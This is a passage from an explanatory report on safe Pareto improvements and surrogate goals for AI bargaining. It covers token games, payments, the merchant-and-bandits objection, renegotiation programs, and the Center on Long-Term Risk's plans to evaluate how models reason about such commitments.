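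Player 1 can forbid its robot to steal and tell it to value each combination of projects as if it were still stealing. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. Its payoffs for the four combinations are all 1 higher than before, so the robots face the same strategic problem when choosing projects. Whichever projects they choose, both players gain at least 1.

If only Player 1 can commit, it could order its robot to work honestly on the project it prefers, and Robot 2's best reply would be to follow. But Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that Player 2 may be determined to resist such pressure, out of a sense of fairness or to protect a reputation. Player 2 has less reason to resist an SPI.

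Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI that follows from their two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Removing dominated actions is easy, but it is hard to match the remaining actions to actions in the full game so that every outcome improves or stays the same. In the Demand Game, each country has two remaining actions to match with two of its original four, which gives 12 possibilities per country and 144 in all. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of remaining actions, so the search is practical only if few remain.

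### Promises that others can check

It may be hard to prove that a representative is pursuing altered payoffs, especially if the decisions happen inside someone's head. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, looked for SPIs that rely only on promises others can check by watching what the players do. A court or concern for reputation could enforce such promises, and the original players could play for themselves. CLR's grant fund paid for part of the work.

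The simplest such promise is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob. She would normally slip in loopholes, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which is less useful to both of them. If Alice publicly renounces loopholes, Bob no longer needs to insist on this, and they can bargain as before over a better contract. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has a disarmament SPI is NP-complete. Checking whether a particular disarmament is an SPI is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same shape, which is probably easier than an NP-complete problem.

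The players can also choose their actions through a token game. They first promise which actions in the original game, or which lottery over actions, will follow from each pair of tokens. Each then privately writes down a meaningless token, and they reveal the tokens together. The promises determine the token game's payoffs. If the token game is isomorphic to the original game and better at every outcome, it is an SPI. When lotteries are allowed, a computer can quickly decide whether a suitable token game exists.

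Token games can't help in Clifton's version of Chicken. If one driver swerves and the other drives on, their payoffs are −1 and 1, and no other outcome in the game is better for one without being worse for the other. An SPI must therefore leave these payoffs unchanged, whichever driver swerves. But an isomorphism allows only one scale factor and one shift for each player, so a rule that leaves two of a player's payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged, including the −10 for a crash. For two players, this kind of SPI is impossible whenever the outcomes that could happen by default include two different pairs of payoffs that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. If they include no such pair, an SPI of this kind always exists.

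Oesterheld and Conitzer had already pointed out another difficulty with Chicken. The winner's reward is admiration for accepting a grave risk, and a driver who only picks a token may not earn that admiration.

The last kind of promise depends on what a player would have done anyway. For example, a player might be known to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. If all the players can credibly reveal their default actions, they can promise to replace any needlessly bad outcome with a better one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an SPI then exists whenever default play could lead to such an outcome. In Clifton's Chicken, the drivers could replace a crash with two swerves. But they must settle their defaults independently of this promise. A driver who could still choose would say "drive on", because the promise would turn a crash into two swerves.

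### Payments, burnt money and bets

The same pair, Sauerberg and Oesterheld, extended token games in November 2026 in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Its main example is Chicken with Concede, in which Player 2 has an extra option.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

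Conceding is always worse for Player 2 than swerving, so by default Player 2 never concedes. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6. If the players can pay each other, they can use this outcome to build a better token game, in which every payoff v from the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5.

| Tokens | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How the players produce them |
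|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays 4 |

The lottery's expected payoff is 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2. The new game is isomorphic to the original without the option to concede, and no outcome is worse for either player. A crash remains possible because without that threat both players would have more reason to dare. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each dares a sixth of the time in both games, but real crashes fall from about 2.8% of plays to about 1.2%, and each player's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

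Payments can help even when no action is dominated. Suppose Player 2 can't concede, and Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 from daring when Player 2 swerves. The players can then raise Player 1's payoff in a clash from −9 to −6 without changing any of Player 2's payoffs.

A promise to destroy value can also create an SPI. Suppose the players in Chicken with Concede can't pay each other. No outcome improves on 1, 5 for one player without hurting the other, so an SPI must leave it unchanged. Since 1 lies between Player 1's best and worst payoffs, any rescaling around it would lower some of them, so Player 1 can't gain. Player 2 can gain, but only if Player 1 still gets −9 when both choose "dare". The players can arrange this by swerving and then burning 12 of Player 1's payoff and 8 of Player 2's, which leaves them with −9 and −5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in two-player games where ordinary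 token games offer no SPI, burning money can benefit only one of the players.

Payments between the drivers also fail in Clifton's Chicken, because every outcome except a crash has the same total payoff of 0. But the drivers could sell a security to an outside bettor. They would promise always to swerve, and use the tokens only to decide who pays whom. If both chose "drive on", each would pay 10 to whoever holds the security. The drivers would then face the same incentives as in Chicken, but nobody would crash. If the bettor puts the chance of both choosing "drive on" at 1%, as in the randomised equilibrium, the security is worth 0.2. Each driver gets half of that, which offsets the expected loss of 0.1 from playing the original game.

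This works only if the bettor can't influence the game and the players learn nothing about each other from the price. Both payments and bets also require that players can transfer value without loss or limit. That assumption may be reasonable in a commercial dispute, but it is much less reasonable for the threats that worry CLR most, because the payment would have to be as bad for the player as having the threat carried out.

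### How common are games with an SPI?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the methods on 350,000 random two-player games, with 50,000 of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. They drew each payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared the methods with "simple" SPIs, in which the players just agree on one outcome or lottery that is at least as good for both as anything that could happen by default.

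| Method | Games with an SPI | Games in which both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Altered payoffs for representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Altered payoffs, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Without payments, SPIs are uncommon. A token game can also implement a simple agreement, so its more elaborate uses add only about 1.5 percentage points. Payments more than triple the average gain in total payoff from token games. But in most of the games that a token game with payments can improve, only one player benefits.

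If the players also rule out any action that is worse than some random mixture of others, the share of games with an SPI rises to 8.5% for altered payoffs, 13.5% for token games and 51.6% for token games with payments.

Random games are a poor guide to how often SPIs would be available in real conflicts. In a typical conflict, one outcome is terrible for everyone and the parties disagree about the rest, but independently drawn payoffs don't reproduce this structure. Real parties may also have harmless substitutes for fighting that a small table of random numbers leaves out. The figures are more useful for comparing the methods. Using token games and payments is the most widely applicable method, but players disagree more often about which SPI they prefer. They did so in 8.4% of all games, compared with 0.2% for altered payoffs alone.

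## Would each party agree to such a change?

An SPI leaves every party at least as well off as the default, but taking part in one may change how the others bargain. In the Demand Game, the SPI replaced a war with a payoff of −3 for each country with an unarmed clash that gives each 1. Suppose Bobbesia knows about this change before it appoints its commission, and let q be the probability that Aliceland's commission demands the desert. By default, Bobbesia gets 2 − 5q on average if its commission makes a demand and 1 − q if it refrains, so it prefers a demand only if q is below a quarter. Under the SPI, a demand gets it 2 − q and refraining still gets it 1 − q, so it does better with a commission that always demands the desert. If Aliceland would otherwise have won the desert, its payoff falls from 2 to 1, which gives it a reason to refuse the SPI.

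The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this among three risks that could keep parties from agreeing to an SPI. A counterpart might also stay out of the SPI and bargain harder against anyone willing to join. Aliceland can refuse to take part if Bobbesia raises its demands in response to the SPI, but refusing doesn't help if Bobbesia never joined.

The remaining risk is that both parties want an SPI but insist on different ones, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. Aliceland might propose that whenever both commissions demand the desert, Aliceland gets it, for a payoff of 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. Bobbesia might propose the reverse. Either rule is better for both countries than a war, but if neither gives way, they fight. Oesterheld has argued that the problem matters less in the conflicts that inspired surrogate goals, because any SPI that can't be improved further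 would remove most of the harm in those conflicts.

### The merchant and the bandits

With funding from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Vojta Kovařík wrote a set of objections to surrogate goals in 2021. His main objection is that the usual framing is unrealistic, because safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) work fully as intended only if the parties otherwise behave as if nobody had invented them. He compares this to a fairy who appears after the players' representatives have left and offers the players a contract none of them expected.

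In his example, a merchant sends a caravan through a forest where bandits demand a share of the goods. If the bandits are armed and the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides. Under an SPI, the bandits would come unarmed and the caravan would respond as if they had weapons. These are the merchant's payoffs:

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
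| **Caravan resists** | −2 | 9 |
| **Caravan gives in** | 3 | 4 |

By default the bandits come armed, the caravan gives in, and each side gets 3. If the bandits leave their weapons at home, the merchant gets 4 if the caravan still gives in, but could get 9 by telling it to resist. Resisting is the better choice once more than half of the bandits are unarmed.

The bandits then earn less than the 1 they could get by farming, so they quit. Kovařík also considers replacing the bandits with rangers who take a share of the goods but keep the forest clear of monsters. If the rangers quit, they get 1 and the merchant gets −1, although each got 3 before anyone used an SPI. This can happen without anyone deliberately cheating, because merchants whose caravans happen to resist will earn more, and their methods will spread. If the bandits can visibly commit to a policy beforehand, they will choose to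 come armed, because the caravan then gives in.

Oesterheld replied that he and others already knew about this assumption, and agreed that it would be a problem if someone who planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years made other decisions differently in the meantime. But he thought the assumption could hold in some realistic cases. An agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals. Two people could also send lawyers whose pay depends on the payoffs in the substitute game. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would earn more by ignoring this. Oesterheld conceded that the client might hire a more aggressive lawyer, and Kovařík suspected that people are better at picking such lawyers than they realise.

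Kovařík accepted that his objection fails if the caravan can commit to acting as it would have if bandits always came armed. He had no idea how people could make that commitment, since a world where bandits could not come unarmed would have had a different history. He thought the commitment was more realistic for an AI far more powerful than its rivals.

He also asked why people don't already use SPIs, if they work. Perhaps they do, as when two people shout at each other instead of fighting. He guessed, with 75% confidence, that SPIs would turn out to restate informal methods people already use, with similar benefits and limits. Oesterheld found this claim unclear and said it was easy to construct somewhat plausible situations in which SPIs matter a great deal. CLR has since collected possible precedents, including single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which Plains warriors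 won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. These precedents are suggestive, but the champions and warriors didn't have to prove that the milder contest left their demands unchanged.

### Better than the default, but is it the best choice?

Oesterheld raised a separate problem in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that an SPI may improve on every strategy in some set of defaults, but the parties can also choose strategies outside that set. This leaves open why they should prefer the SPI to those other strategies.

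In the Demand Game, for example, Aliceland could reject both the default and the SPI, bind its commission to demand the desert, and tell Bobbesia it has done so. If it expects Bobbesia to back down, it expects a payoff of 2, which may be more than it expects from the SPI. The proof that the SPI beats the default doesn't cover this third option.

One answer Oesterheld proposes is to split the decision into steps, which he calls decision factorization. A party first adopts a surrogate goal and only then decides whether to make other commitments, so the surrogate goal is in place whatever it decides. This answer depends heavily on the order of the steps, and an agent that has already committed itself can't use it. Another approach is to find a change that improves on any strategy the parties might choose, so that no third option remains.

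### Keeping the demand but softening the fight

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) takes this second approach. In its program games, each player chooses the program that does best on average given its beliefs about which program the other will submit. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the players can still end up in conflict.

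The proposed solution is a renegotiation program. It contains the program the player would otherwise have submitted and adds a proposal for what to do if the original demands lead to conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which A and B are negotiating over the values of a superintelligent successor. A's original program demands a 50% share for its own values. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B's program triggers the device.

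Suppose both submit renegotiation programs instead. Each program checks that the other is also a renegotiation program, then works out what the two original programs would have done. The original programs would have triggered the device, so the renegotiation programs compare their proposals. Both propose that A and B try to take over without doomsday devices, and because the proposals match, A and B do so. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so they still fight, but less destructively.

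If the proposals hadn't matched, the programs would have behaved like the originals. A's program would also have behaved like its original if B had submitted its original program. So A gains from its proposal if B makes the same one, and otherwise seems to lose nothing.

A does lose something if B treats it worse for making the offer. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that each player is certain the other won't punish renegotiation. This means that when no renegotiation takes place, the other player's program must respond to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the original program alone. They prove that, under this assumption, a player never does worse in expectation by turning its program into a renegotiation program. They also assume that an indifferent player will choose to renegotiate.

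### Offering a set of fallbacks

A and B might not have made the same proposal, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each player offer a set of fallbacks. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The first principal gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and the second gets 1. In slot 2 the payoffs are reversed, and in slot 3 each gets 1. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and both get 0.

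Suppose the first assistant insists on slot 1 and the second on slot 2. As a fallback, the first offers to accept slot 1 or any outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either principal. The second does the same with slot 2. The outcomes included in both offers give each principal at most 1, and the best of these is slot 3, so they meet then. They don't have to agree on whether slot 1 or slot 2 is fairer. If the second assistant had also been willing to accept slot 1, both offers would have included it, and the first principal would have got 3. The first assistant gets a meeting in either case and keeps its chance of getting the best slot for its principal.

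The players need a common rule for choosing among the outcomes that are in both of their sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to fight over this rule, because a player who dislikes it can change its own set to compensate. Each player also needs to adapt its set to the other's program, because an assistant that always offered slot 3 might end up with it even when a particular opponent would have accepted a slot that was better for the assistant.

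In this game, a principal who gives in completely gets 1, which is also the least that either principal gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither can do better without the other doing worse. The main theorem generalises this by showing that, under the assumptions about beliefs, each player is willing to add fallbacks that, if everyone adds them, leave nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded to the others.

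The players don't offer more because, if the first assistant offered a fallback that gave the second principal more than 1, the second assistant might refuse slot 1 to get it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation can't guarantee the players anything better than this bound.

The guarantee is useful only when fighting is worse than surrender. In the territorial dispute from Clifton's agenda, war was worth 3 to one country and 1 to the other, while giving up the territory was worth 0. War already satisfies the guarantee, so they might still fight. In the doomsday example, A and B would presumably both rather let the other's values prevail than set off the device. The theorem would then rule out the device, and CLR worries most about threats of this kind.

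### What each side has to believe and check

The assumption that nobody will punish an offer seems reasonable if the offer comes with a condition. Suppose A offers B a fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder against parties that use SPIs. B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder, so A shouldn't expect B to do so. But the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the published version of the program for offering sets makes its extra offer without this condition, so B has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Adding the condition appears to solve the problem, but as of April 2026 CLR still had to confirm this formally. The theorem remains valid because it assumes that B won't respond this way, but the published program gives A less reason to believe that assumption.

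B might also base its demands only on whether A uses SPIs at all, because A might be able to exploit B's looking closely at A's program. B could then demand more of anyone who uses SPIs. A's condition would not help if B had chosen to stay out of the SPI anyway.

B must also be able to inspect A's program closely enough to verify both what A commits to and what A would have done if B had submitted something else. Otherwise B can't tell whether A raised its demands because B was willing to renegotiate. CLR wants to find out whether a surrogate goal could make this verification easier. If A gives its AI a surrogate goal and lets the AI do all the bargaining, B might only have to check that the AI has that goal.

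The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and commit independently. In a commitment race, though, one party may announce its demands first to influence the other. CLR reports that in unpublished work the main argument doesn't seem to depend on independent commitments, but it hasn't checked this precisely.

### Demands made in expectation of an SPI

Even if B can see that joining won't raise A's demands, A may have chosen higher demands because it expected B to join. This is similar to what economists call moral hazard, as when people take more risks because they have insurance. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that B might impose on A before agreeing to an SPI.

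Participation independence means that A makes the same demands whether or not B takes part, so taking part does not weaken B's bargaining position. The programs in the theorem satisfy this condition because the players choose them independently and the programs keep their original demands.

Foreknowledge independence means that A makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that B wouldn't take part. An agent can satisfy the first condition but not this one. In DiGiovanni's example, A demands 60% whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that B wouldn't. If B stays out and demands 50%, the demands add up to 110%, so A and B have a real conflict. They could have split the prize equally if A had never counted on an SPI.

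Kovařík's merchant violates foreknowledge independence in the same way, by telling the caravan to resist because the bandits will probably be unarmed. CLR hasn't settled whether parties would insist on this condition. DiGiovanni says the precise argument for it is less clear than the argument for participation independence, though some researchers consider the condition important. At the least, an AI that satisfies it won't cause additional conflicts with others that refuse to use SPIs.

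If foreknowledge independence matters, developers may need to give an AI its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has the goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has no reason to make reckless demands. An AI that makes its demands first does so expecting the surrogate to absorb the damage. Someone who delays the surrogate goal for 20 years could make many such decisions in the meantime, even unintentionally.

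### Losing the option

CLR's April 2026 agenda is mainly about keeping SPIs available. DiGiovanni, who wrote it and leads this work, worries that early AI systems or the people overseeing them could rule out SPIs by mistake. They might hastily lock in a crude demand, or bargain in a way that gives others less reason to agree. They might also remove the ability to adopt an SPI, for instance with the strict rule against changing an AI's values described in section 2. CLR hopes to compile a checklist of such mistakes and persuade AI companies to avoid them where this takes little effort.

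CLR thinks AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. A generally capable AI may not reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and a single failure could be catastrophic. This is a modest case for the work, since it depends on CLR being able to improve odds it already thinks are good.

CLR's agenda includes plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for them, and whether they suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable. Other tests would look for misunderstandings, overconfidence about unsettled questions, and failures to gather information before high-stakes decisions. CLR plans to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents in more realistic settings. It wants to look only for unambiguous mistakes, because training a model to be wary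 of commitments in general could also delay the commitments that SPIs need.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), described in section 2, tested whether models could carry out a surrogate goal that someone else had specified. With these tests, CLR wants to learn whether models would think of such an option themselves and avoid ruling it out. CLR's informal impression from using the models available in April was that they were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though they helped with some tasks. It expected that the range of tasks models could help with might soon grow quickly.

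By the summer, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and it was building a benchmark for how well models understand and reason about SPIs (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026). In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) roughly outlined which mistakes should count as unambiguous and invited others to help with the next tests. CLR said its very limited capacity was holding back progress, and it planned a four-week course for August to find more people to work on the problem.
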